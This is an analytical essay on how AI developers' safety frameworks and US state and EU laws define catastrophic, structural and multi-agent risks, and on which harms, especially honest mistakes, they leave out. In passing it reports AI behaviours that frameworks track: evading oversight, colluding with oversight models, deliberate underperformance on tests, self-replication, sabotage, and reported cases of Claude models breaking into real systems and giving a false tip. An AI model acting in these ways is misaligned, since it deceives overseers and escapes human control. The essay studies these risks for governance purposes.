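"Multi-multi" refers to the number of human parties and AI systems involved. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems and put the number of human parties first. "Single/multi" therefore means one person or institution delegating to several systems, and "multi/multi" means several delegating to several. They observe that most technical safety research has focused on the single/single case, and argue that this case will not last, because once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, others will want a share of the control, the system's creators will want to sell copies, and rival groups will want to build their own.

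Getting each system to do what its owner wants does not solve the multi/multi problem because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, AI agents that are perfectly aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. Critch and Krueger give arguments on both sides of whether people could deal with this when it arises. For example, countries signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But in the First World War, military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun, with terrible loss of life. Critch and Krueger do not predict which pattern AI will follow, but they recommend working out technical solutions in advance.

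Shah and colleagues say that most harm from failures of multi-multi alignment would be primarily structural by their definition. But one of Critch and Krueger's own examples shows that such a failure need not be structural. Group A deploys a powerful AI system that lacks one key ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that A's system finds and uses to gain that ability, making it too powerful for humanity to stop. Neither group is solely responsible, but the disaster fails the counterfactual test because either group could have kept it from happening in this way, A by preventing its system from using outside algorithms or B by not publishing.

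The test works well for the two developers, because either early release is enough to create the danger, but badly for Groups A and B, because the danger requires both contributions. Someone looking back can easily find a change that would have prevented the harm, but the groups may not have known what each other was about to do, and so may have had no reason to make that change.

### Whether "structural" names a class of risks

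Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Even stories in which an AI system escapes human control usually involve developers racing one another and finding excuses to cut corners. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, similarly treats accidents and misuse as connected to and influenced by a wider social and technical system.

If incentives contribute to nearly every disaster, though, "structural" may describe a kind of cause found almost everywhere rather than a separate class of risks. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author make this objection in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws mostly on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work. They call structure a perspective that people can take on any risk, so they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. Krueger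 recommends the post as a good primer but then makes a claim about that proportion. Whittlestone and her co-author suggest asking instead how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much of that risk could be removed by changing incentives.

The co-author later went further and commented that the idea "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". In the co-author's view, things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and nobody can say exactly when a disaster is "mostly" about incentives. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent made a similar complaint about multi-agent risks, calling them "more a catalyst of other risks" than a particular risk of their own.

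The objection is right about the Uber crash, which involved an inattentive operator, a faulty vision system and bad incentives. Calling it structural instead of an accident would hide the roles of the operator and the vision system. But Whittlestone and her co-author also describe cases that involve no malice or incompetence, such as scenarios where capable, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. Someone who looked only for accidents and misuse would miss these cases.

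The counterfactual test also distinguishes between risks that are all described as problems of "incentives". Competition may lead a company to fit a cheap sensor, but if a better sensor would remove the danger, one party can fix the problem. A regulator could make the distinction more precise by estimating how much of a risk would remain after the most effective change that any single party could make. In the original game with two developers, all of it would remain. If their accident risks were independent, about 53% would remain (10 of 19 percentage points), and with ten such developers, about 94% would. Real cases are much harder to estimate because they depend on how everyone else would respond. A developer that delays a release may persuade its rivals to delay too, or may just give them more time to get ahead.

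## Which risks do AI developers' frameworks cover?

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, largely because it fears that a developer who slows down alone will only let less careful rivals take the lead. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and opens by describing competition among developers as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but nobody has enough reason to go first. This is a structural risk, though the policy doesn't call it one, and Anthropic sets no threshold for it.

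The other frameworks also name risks that they don't assess. A framework names a risk if it mentions it as a possible source of severe harm. It assesses the risk only if it also provides a threshold, a test or a required analysis. The table shows which risks the frameworks of three leading developers name and which they assess. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025 and is revising it.

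| Framework | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Assessed: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Assessed, together with automated AI research | Not named | Named, as something automated AI research could worsen |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Assessed: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Assessed, mainly when a model is dangerous in a tracked category | Not named | Touched on, in remarks about persuasion and cyber defence |
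| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Assessed: chemical and biological weapons | Assessed: sabotage by AI systems | Not named | Named: competition among developers, the global balance of power |

### Weapons, hacking and automated research

Google DeepMind sets misuse thresholds in three domains: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks and manipulation. A fourth domain combines AI research with misalignment. Its lowest threshold applies to a model that understands its own situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that it might significantly undermine human control. A model reaches one of the two higher thresholds when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

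OpenAI adds five research categories to the three areas it tracks. Four cover model misbehavior: carrying out a long attack without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and copying themselves, and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI says nobody can study fully without access to classified information. OpenAI's description of undermining safeguards includes a model "colluding with oversight models". This would be a multi-agent risk, but it is also misalignment, because the systems work together to evade control. None of the eight categories covers honest systems that interfere with each other.

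Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI both track. A company may still address a risk that has no threshold. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI make similar statements about their wider safety work. But risks outside a framework do not go through the formal process that can delay a release.

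Other developers' frameworks are generally narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they cover the main risks in the research literature. For chatbots, it takes these to be cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control through autonomous AI research. Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50%, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon 25%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four such risk domains.

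Meta's method is the most interesting for unintended harm. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways that could produce them. One outcome is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate computer network. In principle, a company working backwards from that outcome could find pathways that don't involve an attacker. For example, a maintenance agent could bring down the network because its map of the system is outdated. However, Meta's published scenario is an attack, with ransom as one possible goal.

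xAI also describes concrete threat scenarios or pathways, but it removed the specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Microsoft has the strongest commitment to internal audit of the twelve, and Amazon suggests that its adversarial testing may reveal new risks. These are useful ways to check whether a company is managing the risks on its list. They help with mistakes or structural risks only if somebody puts those on the list or goes looking for them.

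### Wording that seems to cover mistakes

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". Here "inadvertently" describes how a system acquires the goal, so the threshold does not include systems that cause damage by accident. Later in the same table, Anthropic asks developers to show that models "have not been deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals". Anthropic is concerned that a company might unintentionally train a hostile system, which is misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense. The power-grid agent with the missing maintenance record has no such goal, so it falls outside this threshold.

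The sentence about training also offers the alternative of showing that models are "otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". Read literally, this could include harm from honest mistakes. However, the measures Anthropic suggests are monitoring, limits on what AI systems can change, and evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive and manipulate users. An assessor who followed these suggestions would learn a lot about whether a model is trustworthy but little about whether it has the information it needs.

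OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, which it calls "two of the main ways" that severe harm can come about. That wording allows for other ways, but OpenAI does not name any. Its definition of severe harm includes accidents, since thousands of deaths count whether or not anyone intended them. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk also does not depend on intent, and it includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The companies therefore leave out mistakes and structural risks only later, when they choose which routes to severe harm to study.

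Some of the safeguards against misalignment would also prevent mistakes. OpenAI's list includes restricting a model's permissions so that it cannot take harmful actions, having people and other AI systems check what it does, and making sure it understands even vague instructions. For example, a model that cannot send commands to a power grid won't overload the grid by mistake.

This protection is a by-product with two gaps. OpenAI requires these safeguards based on a model's abilities in a tracked category, so a less capable model in a dangerous job may not get them. The checks are also designed to find models that exceed their authority or hide something, and the power-grid agent does neither.

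Google DeepMind's process for learning from experience has a similar limit. The company updates its risk assessments with information about incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". A serious AI error in a hospital would not obviously qualify, because no domain covers it. Google may well investigate such an error under its other safety practices, but the framework doesn't require anyone to ask whether the same kind of error could happen on a much larger scale.

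### Structural risk as an effect of faster research

Google DeepMind uses the term "structural risks" only in connection with automated AI research. It says that a model's research abilities may "heighten misalignment, misuse, and structural risks" and could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, governments and other institutions will have less time to adapt to each new generation.

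All three companies therefore watch the pace of AI progress, but they draw the line in different places:

- Google DeepMind's lower research threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure attached.
- Anthropic looks for two years' worth of progress in one year, if AI has plausibly caused much of the increase. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.
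- OpenAI's Critical threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A superhuman research agent would also count.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross its threshold if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it by the same amount. The company wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall pace is a reason to expect the trend to continue. Measuring the overall pace also suits structural risk, because institutions have to keep up with that pace, however much of it is due to AI.

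But the pace of AI research is only one cause of structural harm. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems while research continued at its usual speed, and the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash played no part in AI research. Pace is worth measuring, but doing so does not detect these other causes.

The companies' responses to a crossed threshold also deal mainly with other risks. Google DeepMind would protect the model's weights from theft, limit what the model can do, monitor it, and train it to be better aligned. It says its deployment safeguards counter the "misuse or misaligned expression" of dangerous abilities. It offers no remedy for the structural risks it names in the same domain. OpenAI's rule about halting the development of Critical models would at least affect the pace of development, although the company applied it loosely to Astra.

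Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit the strengths of current systems. It recommends that developers whose models cross the threshold restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with them. This would make it harder for a small group inside a company to seize power, which is a form of misuse, but it would not prevent a shift in power through open and lawful use, for example if one country's weapons research suddenly pulled ahead of its neighbours'.

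OpenAI warns that a model at its High level in cybersecurity "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance", which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared in 2019. OpenAI measures how well the model can attack, but not the balance itself, which would depend on how quickly hospitals, banks and governments repair their systems. It also commits to contributing to better policies and tools for defence. That commitment is a response to a structural problem, although OpenAI doesn't call it one.

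The companies differ most clearly over persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It continued to prohibit political manipulation with its products, investigate influence operations, and support state legislation on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It calls the threshold exploratory and says research in this area is at an early stage.

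Google DeepMind's example weakens the argument that a framework can leave out a risk if the remedy lies partly with society. The company also cites the "viability of social defenses" against manipulation, but only as a reason against very costly security for the model's weights. It still tests the model. A developer can measure its own contribution to a problem that it cannot solve alone. However, Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, where somebody uses a persuasive model to do large-scale harm. Its threshold does not cover cases where the public comes to believe the same falsehoods because millions of people separately consult similar systems.

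### Anthropic's collective action problem

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, contained a stronger promise than the current one. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

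In the current version, Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to alone.

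The earlier game with two developers shows that this argument is strong if a single early release creates the whole risk, because testing by only one developer then makes nobody safer. The argument is much weaker if each early release adds its own risk.

Some of the risks in Anthropic's framework resemble the first case. For example, Anthropic's refusals achieve little if a terrorist can get help from a rival's unguarded model. Sabotage by an AI system inside Anthropic is more like the second case, because the company's own precautions reduce that danger even if every competitor is careless. Mistakes are usually like sabotage in this respect, since a rival's faulty medical system does not make Anthropic's errors harmless. The collective action problem therefore gives companies a fairly good reason to coordinate on misuse, but little reason to wait for others before dealing with their own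 systems' mistakes.

Anthropic tries to reduce the problem with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable, highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Promises like these could help in the version of the game where each developer will test if it expects the other to.

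Their usefulness is limited by what developers know about one another. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether the conditions apply. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not commit to doing so. For the longer term, it favours having third parties decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and judge whether they have done so. These third parties would correspond to the regulator who penalises both developers in the game.

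Google DeepMind and OpenAI also take other developers' safeguards into account. Google DeepMind says that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

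These rules rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. This measure makes sense for a company assessing the effect of its own release, but it can hide a structural risk almost completely. In the original game, each developer can truthfully say that its early release adds nothing to the risk already created by the other developer's early release. In the version with ten developers and independent risks, the total risk is about 65%, but each developer adds only about 4 percentage points. The ten contributions come to about 39 points, so adding up accurate reports from all ten developers would miss more than a third of the risk.

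Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken across the industry over time. OpenAI's conditions are partly designed to prevent this. A company that always stays more protective than its least careful rival cannot set a new minimum for the industry, though it can still lower its standards a long way towards that rival's.

Anthropic's framework goes furthest in requiring a company to assess total risk. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the absolute level of risk remaining after safeguards. If it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own share is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Its board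 and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then both approve the report.

This is the closest any of the three companies comes to assessing a structural risk, and it would reveal the missing third in the example above. But Anthropic's Risk Reports only have to cover the dangers in its thresholds, which are weapons, sabotage and automated research. The analysis would show that competition makes those dangers worse. Anthropic would not have to consider a financial cascade among well-behaved agents, or a gradual loss of human control that involves no sabotage.

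### Whether developers justify their exclusions

A developer may have good reasons to leave a risk out of its framework. One of the 65 criteria Stelling and colleagues used was whether companies give those reasons. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and at least two other researchers checked the first scores for consistency. Overall scores for the twelve companies ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

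A company can satisfy the criterion on exclusions by covering all the listed risks and dividing loss of control into more specific dangers. Alternatively, it can justify each omission with scientific literature, published details of its own threat modelling, or the judgment of named outside experts. It gets further credit for saying what would make it start monitoring an excluded risk.

OpenAI scored highest, at 50%. It publishes general tests for including a risk but doesn't explain how the risks it excludes fail them. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%. Meta, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Cohere scored 10%, and Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver scored zero. The median was 10%.

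Cohere's low score shows how demanding the criterion is, because the company does give a reason for leaving out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI. It says that studies of them are often "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This argument has merit, and a similar one could apply to much of the research on structural risk. But Cohere treats immature research as a reason to exclude a danger, whereas OpenAI uses its research categories to keep working on dangers it cannot yet measure.

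Google DeepMind's score is harder to understand. Stelling and colleagues say the company was the only one to cover all four suggested domains, and they praise it for breaking down loss of control. This seems to satisfy the first way of meeting the criterion, though they may have wanted a finer breakdown. They also considered only the frameworks, so Google DeepMind could not get credit for reasons it had published elsewhere. Shah and colleagues' paper explains why it sets mistakes and structural risks aside. The framework cites that paper for safeguards against misuse and misalignment but does not repeat the explanation.

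A larger problem with using these scores to judge how developers treat mistakes and structural risks is that neither is on the list of risks a company must cover or justify leaving out. A company could score 100% without mentioning them. The results show that most companies say little about why they omit well-known dangers such as manipulation. They give no direct evidence about why companies omit mistakes, though a company that doesn't explain the first kind of omission seems unlikely to have explained the second. Although this outside assessment was modelled on aviation, where much safety work concerns honest error, it focuses mainly on attackers and disobedient AI systems, as the AI industry does.

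Another criterion is more promising because it doesn't depend on a list. It measures whether companies search for unknown risks before they release a model, either in new domains or by new routes within familiar ones. No company scored above 10%. On monitoring for new risks after release, Meta scored 63% and no other company exceeded 25%. Monitoring after release suits errors that start small and recur, since a company can correct them before they do much damage, but it is less suited to harms that are severe the first time they occur.

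The scores rate what companies have written, and their practice may be better or worse. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. Some scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since been rewritten. Anthropic must now state in each Risk Report how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, and it could explain there why mistakes are not among them.

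## Which risks do laws, official codes and international reports cover?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework that addresses "catastrophic risk". The law's definition of that term therefore determines which harms these companies must plan for.

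The opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". But their examples are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, none of which is a typical unintended error. The law's binding definition has much the same gap.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster above a certain size, in a single incident, by doing one of a few listed things. Two hypothetical cases show what each element excludes. In one, a power-grid agent that lacks a maintenance record overloads a line in midwinter, and the blackout kills 200 people. In the other, companies and governments hand over decisions to AI systems for twenty years, until people can no longer regain control of them.

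| Element | Blackout | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, is involved | Met, if the agent runs on one | Partly met, since smaller models also contribute |
| The risk is foreseeable and material | Probably met, since engineers know that agents can lack information | Arguable |
| The model materially contributes | Met | Doubtful for any one developer's model |
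| More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property losses exceed $1 billion | Met | Possibly never met, since lost control is neither an injury nor a property loss |
| The harm arises from a single incident | Met | Not met |
| The model does something on a closed list | Not met | Not met, if every system obeys its users |

The blackout fails only on the last element. The list has three kinds of behaviour:

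- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A terrorist could trick a model into helping with a weapon, for example by pretending to design a pesticide. SB 53 covers that case, but it is misuse, because the user intends harm. The crimes SB 53 lists generally require a guilty state of mind. Murder in California requires malice, which can include consciously ignoring a danger to life, but a system cannot consciously ignore a danger it has not detected. The usual charge for a careless killing is involuntary manslaughter, which is not on the list. The power-grid agent does not evade anyone's control either, because it is following its instructions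 when it causes the blackout.

Cyberattacks are the most likely exception. SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack" or mention intent, so a model that attacked a real company because it believed it was in a simulation might qualify if the damage were large enough. The Claude models that broke into real systems during tests came close to this case.

The single-incident requirement can also exclude mistakes. Suppose a medical model recommends the same fatal dose in 60 hospitals over a month, and one patient dies in each. The death toll exceeds 50, but a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 60. Gradual structural harm has no identifiable incident.

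A fast cascade would meet the single-incident requirement but could still fall outside SB 53 for other reasons. If trading agents built on frontier models set off a market crash, they would only have bought and sold shares, which is not on the list. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, legislators also exempted losses in the value of equity, so even a trillion-dollar fall in share prices would not count. SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model contributed materially. In the earlier example with ten developers, each could argue that its contribution was too small.

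A company may go further than SB 53 requires. But it must comply with what it publishes, so it has some reason to keep its legal framework short and put other promises elsewhere.

The law's built-in review is unlikely to close these gaps. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies the law covers. The review does not have to consider the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the risks those companies must assess.

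### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature first chose broader wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Besides weapons, it covered conduct by an AI without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a person did it.

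Gross negligence can mean failing to notice a danger that any reasonable person would have noticed. A power-grid agent that overlooked an obvious warning might have met that standard, but an agent that never received the maintenance record probably would not have. Nobody knows how a court would apply the standard to software. Still, the gross negligence wording came closer to covering mistakes than anything in California's law. The 2025 version also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

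Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, including its closed list. It drops recklessness and gross negligence, and no longer prohibits unreasonably risky releases. It also excludes lost equity. The blackout, the market crash and the gradual loss of control would therefore fall outside the definition, as they do in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

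New York has made it easier to revisit the list of covered risks. From 2028, a new office in its Department of Financial Services must report every year on safety incidents and may recommend changes to any part of the act. The office may also consider requiring developers to report more information.

The act adds to developers' duties under other laws without replacing them. Utility regulators can still investigate a blackout, and bereaved families may still be able to sue for negligence. Legislators can therefore reasonably argue that frontier laws should cover only dangers that no other authority handles. However, a utility regulator normally oversees the company using a model, not the company that built it, and a lawsuit begins only after the harm.

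Illinois is the third state to adopt this kind of law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same closed list, but from 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which California and New York do not. The auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the rules on frameworks. They will have no legal reason to object if a framework does not cover mistakes.

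In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House of Representatives, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The bill largely copies California's definition but adds help with cyber weapons. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, whereas California requires a report only if it causes death or injury. The government would therefore get more information about near misses involving disobedient systems, but not about those involving mistaken ones.

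A Senate draft could reach further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care usually means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and careless mistakes are the standard example of a breach. But the draft would also override state AI laws, so legal coverage would depend on which harms Congress chose to include. Congress has passed neither proposal.

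### The EU's open-ended duty

By contrast, the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, described earlier, sets no minimum number of deaths, does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and does not list forbidden behaviours. Recital 110, one of the explanatory notes that guide how courts read the Act, mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. The blackout or a fast cascade could fit this description. Even gradual harm might qualify, because the definition includes negative effects on "society as a whole".

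The difficult condition is that the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Weak models also make things up, so a developer could argue that ordinary errors are not specific to advanced ones. But utilities and hospitals would give a model important work because it is so capable, and its errors would then do far more damage. Carey argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible legal category, rather than resolving it. A regulator could therefore insist on including mistakes, and a developer could plausibly leave them out.

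Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned the definition into a procedure. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to assess four risks for every covered model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
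- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They do this by considering what might cause harm and how the harm might develop, including whether it would spread quickly, set off further harm or be hard to reverse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must examine a model's "propensities" (how it tends to behave) and "affordances" (the access and surroundings that determine what it can affect) as well as its capabilities.

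Several of the sources of risk in the code have little to do with a hostile user or system:

| Source of risk | Kind of harm it could contribute to |
|---|---|
| A tendency to make things up, or unreliable performance | Mainly mistakes |
| Access to infrastructure and physical systems, or too little human oversight | Mistakes and misalignment |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems | Multi-agent harm, some of it structural |
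| Interaction with other AI systems, or a very large number of users | Multi-agent and structural harm |

The code therefore directs developers to the right sources of risk, which California's definition does not. But it does not require them to manage those sources as risks in themselves. A company must consider whether unreliability could cause systemic harm, and if it reasonably concludes that no such harm would follow, it need not do more on that question. The company makes this judgment itself, although the European AI Office can challenge it.

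Under the code, companies must define tiers based on a model's capabilities to decide whether each of the four mandatory risks is acceptable. For any other risk they identify, they may use different criteria if such tiers do not suit it. A developer could therefore assess the risk of mistakes without treating them as a capability, for instance by setting a maximum error rate for models that control infrastructure.

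### What incident reports can catch

Unlike risk assessment, incident reporting doesn't depend on somebody imagining a harm in advance, so it can catch mistakes that every forecast missed. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly causes certain harms, as DLA Piper (2025) explains. These harms include a single death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights protections, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

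This definition has no condition about intent and no list of behaviours. The word "indirectly" is especially useful for mistakes, because the harm often comes from a person acting on an AI system's output. A doctor who trusts a model's wrong advice and gives a fatal dose directly causes the death, but the model's error contributes indirectly.

Under the code, a company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Samwald and colleagues allow ten days to report a death. Lawyers might argue over whether the blackout was "irreversible", since engineers restored the power, but the 200 deaths would require a report anyway.

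In California, the developer would probably not have to report the same blackout. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and deception that undermines a developer's controls. The blackout could count only as loss of control, which SB 53 does not define, and an agent that gives commands its operator authorised is not obviously out of control.

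Incident reports under the European code should also help prevent later harm. The code requires companies to analyse the root cause of an incident and describe related patterns, such as near misses. A company may then have to reconsider its earlier conclusion that the model's risks were acceptable. If a model had already caused several small power cuts because it lacked maintenance records, an investigator could find the pattern before an operator gave the same model a larger grid to run.

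Incident reporting only works if the developer finds out about the incident. Anthropic took more than two months to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip, even though it was running the model itself. When a customer builds a product on a model, the developer may see even less. Reporting also comes too late if the first incident is a catastrophe. A gradual structural harm may never produce a report, because no single event marks its beginning and no company can identify its own system as the cause.

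### How the definitions shape OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and said at the time that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The newer document was written for both California and the EU, so it shows how a leading developer responds when one law has a closed list of risks and another has an open-ended duty.

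OpenAI combined the two definitions. It took the single-incident requirement and its figures for deaths and property losses from California. OpenAI mentions deaths but not serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts. A chemical leak that killed ten people and seriously injured a hundred would therefore exceed California's threshold but not the figure in OpenAI's summary. However, OpenAI introduces the figures with "including", so its definition may be broader than they suggest.

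OpenAI's published summary of its EU framework lists only the EU code's four mandatory risk categories. It describes a process for identifying systemic risks that draws on OpenAI's own research, outside experts and government agencies, but the EU's instruction to look for other risks has had no visible effect on the list. Because the document is only a summary, OpenAI may have considered unreliability or multi-agent failures and rejected them, but the document gives no reasons for doing so.

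One phrase in OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category does mention unintended harm. The category covers models that enable "attacks or accidents", which follows the wording of the code. It refers to dangerous "materials" as well as weapons, so it could include a model whose bad safety advice to a well-meaning laboratory caused a pathogen to escape.

By the distinction used earlier for company frameworks, OpenAI names accidents in this category but does not assess them. Its tiers depend on whether a model can help a novice create a known threat, help an expert develop a new one, or produce a biological threat without human intervention. These abilities matter for an attack and may also make a laboratory accident worse, but they don't show how often a model gives wrong safety advice. A less capable model could stay in the lowest tier and still be more likely to cause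 an accident.

The loss-of-control category is similar. Its tiers deal with how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people or evade monitoring. OpenAI defines the category partly as the inability to "reliably direct" a model, and a model that honestly misunderstands its instructions could be hard to direct but still score low on deception.

OpenAI's incident process covers more than its tiers do. Its response plan applies to many kinds of safety incidents, including those the company learns about from users, regulators or the press. Staff investigate the root cause and then work out whether the law requires a report. A serious incident can also lead OpenAI to update its assessment of the model. So OpenAI's safety process clearly covers a mistake once it has done serious harm, but has no separate category for mistakes before then.

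### The broader international list

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, covers a broader range of risks, which it sorts into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as unreliability, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. The experts warn that errors by AI agents are especially dangerous because people have less chance to step in before the harm is done. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves, which can build up without any single incident.

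The experts also found that companies' frameworks cover only some of these risks. The state laws do not fill this gap, because their closed lists leave out most of the same risks. The EU code's list of four mandatory risks is narrower than the report's list, but its drafters probably knew about the other risks, since Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the code.

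A better explanation is that the documents serve different purposes. Experts can describe how AI affects employment without deciding who should address it. A legislator who wants to fine a company for neglecting a risk has to specify what the company should have done, and a developer can hardly test a model's effect on national employment before release. That is a good reason to leave slow economic change out of a list of mandatory tests, but a much weaker reason to leave out unreliability, because a developer can measure how often its own model is wrong.

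## Can an AI system's mistake alone cause severe harm?

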